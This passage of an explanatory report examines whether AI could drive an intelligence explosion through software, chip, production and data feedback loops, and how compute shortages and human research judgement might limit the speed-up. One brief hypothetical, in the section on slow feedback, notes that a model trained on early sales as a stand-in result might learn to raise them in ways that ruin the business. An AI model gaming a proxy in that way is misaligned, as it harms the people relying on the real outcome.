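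An invented example shows what this could mean. Suppose software can improve only 1,000-fold before it reaches a limit. Without any unlock, software gets three times better each year until then and compute doubles every year. A fast unlock in software research achieves the whole 1,000-fold improvement in the first year. A slow unlock in chips does nothing for three years and then makes compute grow fourfold a year instead of twofold. The table shows how many times larger effective compute is than at the start:

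| Years | Neither unlock | Fast software unlock only | Slow chip unlock only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 216 | 8,000 | 216 |
| 6 | 47,000 | 64,000 | 373,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 million | 131 million |

The software unlock has an enormous lead after one year but none after a little over six, because slower researchers have by then found the same improvements. The chip unlock overtakes the software unlock after about five years and keeps pulling ahead.

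The early lead still matters. A company with more than 300 times the effective compute it would otherwise have had could do a great deal in a year or two, including things that can't be undone. The comparison also depends on the assumed limit on software improvement. If software could improve a trillion-fold, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, ordinary progress would take 25 years to use up the improvements, and the fast loop might dominate the whole period anyone cares about.

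Hardware also makes the software loop more productive. If r for software is 0.7, doubling a company's compute eventually makes its software about five times better than it would have been on the same date. The extra chips run more AI researchers, who find improvements that let the chips run still more researchers. New chips can also make it practical to use algorithms that didn't suit the old ones. A software loop that has slowed may therefore speed up again when the hardware arrives.

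Better chips can already ease the limit that electricity places on compute. Shan and colleagues report that power for data centres, rather than money or floor space, constrains OpenAI's growth. A grid connection can take longer to get than the chips or the building. A new chip that does twice as much work per watt would double a site's compute without the wait for a larger connection. The revised version of Jalapeño, which a factory is already making, does about 25% more work per watt than the first samples.

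### Could fast software progress shorten the hardware delays?

Forethought argues that AI might shorten the hardware delays, which this report has so far treated as fixed. If the software loop produced far more capable AI within months, that AI could soon take over chip research and look for ways to print chips or build factories faster. In Davidson and colleagues' "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a million-fold and shortens the delays so much that the hardware loops start before any slowdown in software becomes noticeable. In their "gradual" scenario, software and chip research can't sustain acceleration by themselves, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as the production loop gets going.

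Some delays can probably shrink. Companies have already found ways around a few of them without superhuman AI. For example, xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre largely with on-site generators because the grid connection lags far behind. AI could probably also find ways to get more chips out of existing factories, which would avoid the wait for new ones.

Rapid copying is at least physically possible, because living things do it. Davidson and colleagues note that a pair of fruit flies could produce about 200 adults in eight days, each with a small brain, so their number doubles roughly every day. If effective compute could double that fast, AI progress would be about 100 times faster than it has been recently. They admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that chips might take longer to make. A fly also assembles itself from food that is easy to find, while a chip factory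 needs extremely pure materials and some of the most complicated machines ever built.

ASML's printing machines are probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Doubling the number of chip factories requires more of these machines, which requires more of the tools that make their parts, and so on down the supply chain. Davidson and colleagues note that automating only the final assembly of a factory would involve a much shorter delay than automating this whole chain. They argue that the slowest parts needn't determine the overall speed, since AI would automate the quicker ones first and use the resulting progress to speed up the rest. That is plausible for chip design, which is mostly done on a computer, but harder to believe for a new manufacturing process, because engineers have to run silicon wafers through a real production line to learn why some of the chips fail.

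Robots have the same problem. Much better AI might control a robot well immediately, but existing factories would have to make the first few million robots, using parts from suppliers whose businesses people had built at ordinary speed. Permits and local opposition could also slow construction. Davidson and colleagues suggest that China, Saudi Arabia and other countries willing to expand industry quickly might therefore play a larger part in a full-stack explosion than in one driven by software. The first pass through the production loop would probably take years even with excellent software, and only later passes could benefit fully from robots and factories designed by AI.

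## Can AI produce the data that better AI needs?

If a model can produce training data that makes its successor better, this feedback loop needs no new factories, and the main delay is the wait for the next training run. But some data records events in the world, such as whether a new product sold, and AI can't collect that data faster than the events happen.

### Four kinds of data work

Language models start by learning from enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and AI already helps to choose that text. Developers can train a small model to predict which web pages will make a larger model perform better, then discard the rest. They can test such a filter fairly quickly. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compared collections of text in training runs of up to 10^19 calculations, which a single modern AI chip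 can do in less than a day. But customers benefit only when a company next trains a full-sized model.

AI also writes training examples from scratch. Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, according to AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Feedback takes about as long as it does for filtering. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that the difficulty is quality, as models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models that also get some human writing.

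A practice environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Mechanize, a startup that built such environments for AI companies, compared each task to a job applicant's take-home test, with instructions, time to work and a grader. AI can help build these environments. For example, one model can put a bug into a working program, and the program's existing tests will show whether another model has fixed it. For short tasks, the score arrives within minutes.

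People still seem to do much of the work on the best environments. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize. According to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Google has since completed a deal to hire from the company, and one of Mechanize's founders now works at Google DeepMind. Google would be unlikely to have considered that price if its own models could already build equally good environments unaided.

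Records of real jobs are usually the slowest data to collect. Self-driving car companies get driving data from cars on the road, and some employers now record office work. AI can sort these records, but it can't produce its own until somebody uses it for the job, which may take months or years. Where AI can't do the job yet, developers pay people to demonstrate it. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

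### How much past progress came from data?

Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, despite having almost the same design and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the skills developers test. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. Matching Qwen3's performance by training on more of Llama 2's kind of data would take vastly more compute.

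Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and calls his case "theoretically just vibes". He proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. The experiment on Patel's website did nearly that, using public designs and collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it only about 15 times more efficient, rather than the 44 times you'd get by multiplying the two gains.

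These results support Millidge for small models but may not apply to the leading ones. Useless text harms a small model more than a large one because the small model has less capacity to spare. Much of the research on model design also went into making very large training runs work at all, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, too.

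The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" "a bit of a misnomer". This could matter a great deal for the research loop. Suppose the returns to research, r, have been 1.2, and two-thirds of past doublings in efficiency came from choosing better text, roughly the share in the experiment. If other improvements don't replace those gains once they have mostly run out, r falls to about 0.4, and a loop that seemed able to sustain itself fades.

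The gains from filtering will probably run out, because most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. The article cites Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could easily test changes to the data, so AI might speed this work up a lot. The remaining gain would then come sooner, but it would not be larger.

Developers can keep building practice environments for much longer. As models improve, they can attempt harder tasks and help build the next environments, so this work could raise the rate of progress instead of producing a one-time gain. But Millidge expects the work to be extremely slow and expensive if experts have to cover every human skill separately. He also sees the need for so much of it as a sign that today's models lack something essential to learning.

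*Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 post, argues that better RL environments probably won't suddenly push progress above its trend. Companies have been improving their environments for some time, so the trend already includes part of the effect. They may have to keep building better ones just to keep progress on trend.

### A result after a minute or after a year

Practice environments work best where results arrive quickly. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, points out that in software, actions are cheap and their consequences immediate. Compare a small programming problem, which a computer can check within a minute, with opening a shop and finding out after a year whether it makes money. If a model has to see each result before it tries again, a year allows this many rounds of learning:

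| Task | Time per round | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A small programming problem | 1 minute | 525,600 |
| An hour of programming and a one-minute check | 61 minutes | About 8,600 |
| A sales plan, judged on quarterly results | 3 months | 4 |
| A new shop, judged on its first year | 1 year | 1 |

Very fast rounds of attempting a task and checking the result can produce superhuman ability within hours. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered chess in four hours of training. Programming loses some of this speed as tasks get longer, even if checking the result still takes only a minute.

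Running more copies of the model, or making it think faster, doesn't fix the problem with the shop. Ten thousand copies could open 10,000 shops and learn a lot from comparing them, but they would still have to wait a year before using those lessons in the next attempt.

Records of old shops would help more because their results are already known, though they only cover things that people tried. Early sales figures could also stand in for the final result, but the model might learn to raise early sales in ways that ruin the shop later.

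### When using AI creates the data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model a whole economy in which work produces data as a by-product. People or AI do each task, whichever costs less, and all work on a task adds to the data about it. How productive AI is at the task depends on that data:

productivity of AI at a task = f × D^η

D is the amount of data, and f is higher for tasks where AI learns more from each unit of work, perhaps because the results are easy to check. The exponent η (eta) lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. More data makes AI better at the tasks it already does and eventually makes it cheaper than people at other tasks. Total output and the amount of new data both grow.

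If η is 0.5, doubling AI's productivity at a task takes four times as much data. If the task produces the same amount of data every year, starting from nothing, AI's productivity doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 4, but takes until the end of year 16 to double again.

Diminishing returns like these make full automation slow. With a fixed stock of capital, including computers, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks according to a power law. In a hypothetical case, the share halves between year 1 and year 4, again by year 16 and again by year 64, whereas an exponential decline would halve it at regular intervals. People keep the last tasks because AI is still so inefficient at them that hiring people costs less than using scarce compute.

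Automation can also stop before it reaches every task. If one task can easily replace another, the economy relies more on the tasks AI already does well and collects still more data about them. If learning about one task doesn't help with others, automation can stop early when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks replace each other, is above 1/η, or 2 in this example. Farboodi and colleagues find that AI eventually automates every task if data about each one helps with some others and these links connect all the tasks, directly or indirectly.

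In this model, the data loop is slow by itself. Adding the money loop, in which the economy invests its output in more capital, makes growth infinite in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. However, the model has no delay between doing a task and learning from it, and Ord's theorem rules out such growth if every pass through the loop takes some minimum time.

The model also assumes that all work produces usable data, even when people do it. In reality, someone has to record the work, and a developer can't learn from its system's mistakes in a job until customers trust the system enough to use it. Farboodi and colleagues call the lack of initial data a "cold start" problem, and they think paid experts and workplace recording may eventually solve it.

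Even after that, a pass through the loop can take a long time. A hospital, for example, has to adopt the system, treat patients with its help and see how they do. The developer then needs permission to use the records before it can train a better model.

Nobody has measured the strength of this loop, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two large suppliers of training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from AI companies. That is far less than AI companies spend on compute. If these companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending is a rough guide to its elasticity, so bought data would matter much less than compute, but this comparison leaves out the data they get free from the web and their own users.

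### Would a lack of data stop a rapid acceleration?

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize's founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) try to explain why AI models outperform most engineers on narrow programming tasks but still need close supervision. They argue that reinforcement learning makes models good at the tasks they practised, but that those skills transfer poorly to other work.

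They blame this on a shortage of data, not on the algorithms. They argue that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough compute. They propose training models on recordings of professionals first, so that the models succeed at least some of the time, and then letting them practise in much richer environments. The environments of 2025 were crude. Few let several AI systems work together, for example, and simulated office software often lacked basic features.

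Grading is harder to fix. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it can't easily assess whether the code will be simple to maintain or whether a model understood a customer who only vaguely knew what they wanted. Such mistakes may take months to show, so this part of programming is more like the shop than the one-minute problem.

The founders therefore expect AI to fully automate software engineering only late, probably after it has taken over much other office work. If they are right, an AI company couldn't fully automate its own research long before AI had spread through the economy. But their conclusion depends on how many environments it would take before skills transfer well, which they don't estimate. They also had a commercial interest in the answer. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched Mechanize to produce this kind of data, they pointed out that American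 workers earn about $18 trillion a year.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper on data bottlenecks, expects the opposite order, in which AI first matches human AI researchers, then improves its own software very quickly inside a data centre, and only afterwards learns most other jobs. He still largely agrees with Mechanize's founders that a lack of data could significantly delay the start, because AI has plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement.

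Davidson expects data to slow the acceleration but not stop it once AI has matched human researchers. Better software gets the same result from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, so progress doesn't require ever more data.

He does concede two difficulties. Developers now improve their data mostly by capturing what human experts know, so going beyond that level would require AI to produce better examples than any that exist. He calls the second difficulty a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it, but no such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented.

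Davidson argues that data problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive generations of AI would otherwise have taken six, five and four months to develop. If each takes 50% longer, they take nine, seven and a half, and six months, so progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

This depends on the penalty staying the same. If it grew from 50% to 100% and then 150%, the three generations would take nine, ten and ten months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Nobody knows how much harder it gets to produce better data above human level. Davidson notes that data in many areas is already close to that level, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the penalty is probably small. He also concedes that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, are too aggressive if much of the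 past trend came from data improvements that will now get harder.

Davidson's argument for the rest of the economy assumes that AI will invent a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs. He argues that learning methods transfer well even when trained models don't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. AI with such a method could learn from recordings made by 1,000 people in each job, using screen capture and wearable cameras. Within four months, it would have over 300 years of experience in each job. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

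But those 300 years would consist of 1,000 four-month stretches, none of which would show both a decision and its result a year later. Filming people at different stages of their projects would only partly help. A better learning method can't use results that haven't happened yet or that nobody recorded. People learn to run shops with the same limits, so AI could probably still match them, but it would take longer to become far better than them.

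Companies may also refuse to hand over their data. AI vendors now often promise business customers never to train on their data, because customers fear that competitors would benefit. Davidson thinks AI developers could pay companies enough to change their minds, or could train a separate model for each company. These models would learn more slowly, because data from different companies couldn't be pooled.

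Davidson hadn't changed his mind by November 2026, when Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argued for publishing the evidence that AI companies hold. It would be useful to know how many examples each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. Davidson says it is unclear how much this number has fallen for language models. A rapid fall would support his view, while if models still needed new environments for every job, that would support Mechanize's founders.

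## Do shortages of compute or human judgement cancel the gain?

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work in AI research and does it ten times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, eight for AI's part and 20 for the people's, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI's part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so research could go at most five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

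| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Limit if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Making the AI itself faster soon adds little. If AI does 80% of the work, an AI that works 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Automating a larger share of the work helps much more.

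None of this cancels the gain, since making research 3.6 times faster is a very large change. But ideas also get harder to find. If β in the Jones equation is 1, research that has been sped up fivefold returns to its original rate of progress once algorithmic efficiency has also risen fivefold. A limit on the speed-up therefore produces a temporary burst of progress where there might have been a lasting acceleration, and a higher limit makes the burst larger.

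### How much can thinking replace computing?

The calculation above treats each part of the work as fixed. In practice researchers can rearrange it, for example by thinking longer about an experiment so that they need to run fewer of them. Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

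Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether people or AI supply it. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) measures how much compute matters compared with labour, and Forethought sets it at 0.5. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

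The limit appears because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows if ρ is negative. With compute fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, only α^(1/ρ) is left. For a ρ of −0.5 that is 0.5^(−2), so research can go at most four times faster than today. For a ρ of −0.2 it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times. Between today and the limit, the function gives these speed-ups:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
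|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the four cases are nearly the same. Progress in the first few years of automation could therefore be about equally fast whether the ceiling is four times today's pace or a thousand times. The cases differ greatly once labour has grown about a thousandfold, and a company running the millions of AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would have at least that much more labour.

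Epoch AI used this function to argue against an explosion from software alone. Forethought quotes Epoch's main example, an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and caps progress at less than six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

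Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research itself. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). σ is above 1 when labour and compute are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements.

With a fixed stock of chips and full automation, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

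One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute can stand in for researchers, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as expected if compute can easily replace researchers. The estimate was 2.58, which means that whenever the relative price of compute halved, companies used about six times as much per employee. By that estimate, a shortage of compute wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

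Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs, instead of raw compute. Those runs had been growing too. To take a simplified case, if they also grew sixfold each time the relative price of compute halved, each such experiment would become three times as expensive relative to a researcher's pay. If companies still bought the same number per employee, researchers presumably can't do without them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

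The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates wouldn't be affected, because the method uses only changes in compute. If the ratio drifted, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so, because the assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, so the true ratio may be quite different from a third.

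The first estimate isn't very stable either. It drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. In theory, any σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration. But with a σ of 0.89 and equal weights, the cap on progress is still more than 300 times today's pace, so it would hardly matter for years, whereas the cap from a σ near zero would matter almost immediately.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed for this reason. They think the data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so even the half of its simulations in which progress kept accelerating assume this problem doesn't arise.

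### Why Davidson expects a high ceiling

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, doubts that we can learn much about AI laboratories from factory data. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Most of their estimates also cover short periods. Over decades, industries reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful, and ρ moves closer to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

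Factory estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making them cleverer. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. That alone would reach the maximum speed-up allowed by a ρ of −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Davidson also has other reasons for finding a maximum below tenfold hard to believe. Abundant labour could improve every part of the software, stop unpromising experiments early and get more out of small ones, whereas a washing-machine factory has few similar ways to use extra labour.

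Davidson also points out that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment requires. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments, which was supposed to stay fixed, therefore grows during the acceleration.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number doesn't grow this way because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This gives his view only limited support, because the number might have stayed constant at each leading company while it fell for the world as a whole. A company that uses half as much compute for experiments as for its largest training run can do 500 experiments at a thousandth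 of that run's size, however large the run becomes.

Davidson also argues that AI progress can avoid the bottleneck if any one route to better AI does. Small experiments might be enough, or better tools around a model might improve it greatly. This is a good reason not to trust a single value of ρ, though a route that avoids large experiments helps only until it stops yielding improvements.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would do little to slow the early part of an explosion but might well stop the later part. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Forethought's estimate for the software loop is higher, at about 50%, but that is only the chance that progress would accelerate, which is a much easier test to meet.

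### Imagining a slower company

A different way to estimate the speed-up is to ask how much slower AI research would be with worse researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 blog post, compares three imaginary companies. H100s are Nvidia AI chips, and each company gets the same total of about 10 million chip-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
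|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading company | A mixture, including some of the best | All equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its year or less. If making researchers slower, fewer and worse slows progress by a factor of ten, then making them faster, more numerous and better should speed it up by at least as much. The post's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why today's human researchers happen to be just good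 enough that further improvement hardly matters.

AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, each working 50 times as long, so it has 2,500 times the labour. In the substitution function with equal weights, a 20-fold speed-up from that much labour corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, well inside Davidson's range. The speed-up and the range are both educated guesses, so the match doesn't confirm either.

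The post tries to correct for differences between the two steps. For example, large groups duplicate more work, so it increases AutomatedCorp's staff 50-fold but cuts SlowCorp's only to a fifth. It also notes that a week is an awkwardly short time for people to get anything done.

One reader objected that companies have adapted their methods to the amount of compute each researcher has today. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run, so it would do terribly at first. If researchers had always been that slow, they would have learned to automate more of their experiments and to finish training runs in a day. Some of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change, and that part doesn't imply a matching advantage for AutomatedCorp. The reader couldn't say how large the rest of the handicap would be, and it's hard to see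 how anyone could estimate it.

The comparison is evidence against the simplest form of the bottleneck argument. According to the post, compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the dozen years to 2025. Even if the research workforce had grown ten-thousandfold, each researcher would have had a thousand times more compute. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal starting weights, compute's share of a sensible research budget should have dropped from half to about 6%. This is because extra chips would have become nearly worthless, but AI companies plainly don't treat them that way.

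But another reply to the post points out that this works only if raw compute is what matters. The largest training runs grew enormously over the same period, so the number of large experiments per researcher changed far less, and a sceptic can still argue that large experiments are scarce. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point.

If compute is short, the post's author suggests in the discussion, AutomatedCorp might design models for training runs a thousand times smaller than the largest it could afford, so that it could run many experiments at nearly full size. It would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile at 20 times the usual speed. Whether that works depends on what researchers can learn from small models. A critic doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2,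 because models that weak can't reason at all and the experiments would have shown nothing.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

The most direct evidence comes from retraining old designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network most language models used before transformers, at several small sizes. They measured how much more compute the LSTMs needed to predict text as well as the transformers.

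The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gives a ratio of about 77 at the compute scale of 2017. At the scale of 2023, switching to an early form of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 352. A later change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text cut it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain was also greater in large runs. Most other innovations helped about equally at every scale, and each usually saved less than half the compute.

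Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, less than the 6,930-fold figure that Tadepalli used. In both cases, removing the two scale-dependent changes leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold. For someone whose training runs had stayed at 10^16 calculations, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would have brought over ten years.

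These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the 2023 training runs used roughly a million times more compute than the small runs at the start of the fitted trend. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. The study stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models.

Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reached a similar view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), which sorts innovations by whether they work at any size or need a lot of compute to show a benefit. Three that work at any size made a small copy of GPT-2 about 3.5 times more efficient. The transformer and the designs derived from it improved efficiency 10- to 50-fold or more, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that innovations that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99%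 of the total gain, though his team classified most innovations from published papers and didn't test them at several sizes.

If he is right, the gain depends on how easily AI can find the next such innovation without training a huge model to test it. One of his examples suggests this can be hard. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, appeared in 2019, when most models were too small for memory to be a problem. Its value became obvious only after models grew.

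The transformer is a more hopeful example. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it was already far ahead in very small models, and its lead widened as the models grew. Their projection of a 77-fold lead for 2017 is fairly close to an earlier, independent estimate of 60-fold. An automated researcher who tested many designs at several small sizes could have spotted the transformer and made a reasonable guess about its value at a larger size. This supports Davidson's hope that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, at least for designs that show some advantage at small sizes. Extrapolation doesn't help with a design that looks worse than its rivals until it is large, and Gundlach and colleagues think such designs may exist.

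Josephson adds that even small experiments now use a lot of compute. A leading company can test an idea on hundreds of H100s, which is little compared with its main training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, shows how much a developer can do with less compute. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The methods that made this possible work best in large models, so DeepSeek still needed a lot of compute to benefit from them.

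### Why money and automated research may need each other

Finding a better algorithm is only half the problem, because a company also needs enough compute to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in an appendix. Write C for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. Suppose that

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then raise capability only while A is below T. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops at T², however good the algorithms become. With both A and T at 100 to begin with, the possibilities are:

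| What changes | A | T | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms get twice as good | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Compute doubles | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Both | 200 | 200 | 40,000 |

Doubling compute doubles the benefit when better algorithms are already available to use it, but those algorithms provide no benefit without compute.

This is the strongest reason to think that an AI company needs both automated research and the money for more chips. Suppose automated researchers make algorithms ten times better in one year, but the chips bought with AI's earnings take another three years to arrive. For those three years capability doesn't change, and automating research looks like a failure. When compute then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold. Someone looking at the chart would probably attribute the whole increase to the chips, although without the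 research they would have raised capability only tenfold.

The real relationship is surely less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large models because growing compute gave them a reason to look for those. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, though university researchers, who have little, already do some of this. If AIs doing research had to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, they would look for such algorithms too, and they might find a great deal that people have missed.

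So past data probably exaggerate how much a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. But the shortage would probably still make some difference. Some of the best ideas of the past decade needed larger models to work well, and a company that can't build larger models is limited to ideas that work in smaller ones.

### The work that people still do

Even a company with enough money to order more chips can't order more people with good research judgement. If the 20% of the work left to people consists of choosing what to try and noticing when a result is wrong, no number of AI programmers will make the work as a whole more than five times faster.

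Programming already shows the effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the amount of code each of its engineers adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of an engineer's time and now takes an eighth as long, while the rest of the work takes as long as before. The whole job then goes about 1.5 times faster. The 40% is invented, but even at 80% the job would go only 3.3 times faster. The speedup would be smaller still if the new code is longer than it needs to be or less useful.

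A better test is whether more AI labour keeps producing more research. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements for much less than that, but found almost no more after a few thousand dollars per run, once they had found the easy ones.

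This matters for the substitution function, which treats AI labour as equivalent to human labour. If the ten-thousandth AI researcher only rediscovers what the first hundred found, the true value of L is far lower than the number of copies implies, and research may stall long before compute limits it. But the agents' results come from one run on one small task. In an AI laboratory, people can give the agents a new problem when they get stuck, and each new model may be able to make discoveries that the last could not.

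AI may soon supply research judgement too. In Anthropic's own comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The comparison covers individual decisions, not broader ones such as what a laboratory should work on for the next year. AI also still fails at some work that people find tedious rather than difficult. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

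The human share of the work therefore keeps changing, and the limit changes with it. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon removes about 60% of the research that only people can do. If that share starts at 20%, two doublings reduce it to 8% and then 3.2%, and the fixed-share limit rises from 5 to 12.5 and then about 31. So a bottleneck that seems decisive today may be temporary, although the estimate is doubtful and the last tasks might be much harder to automate than the first.

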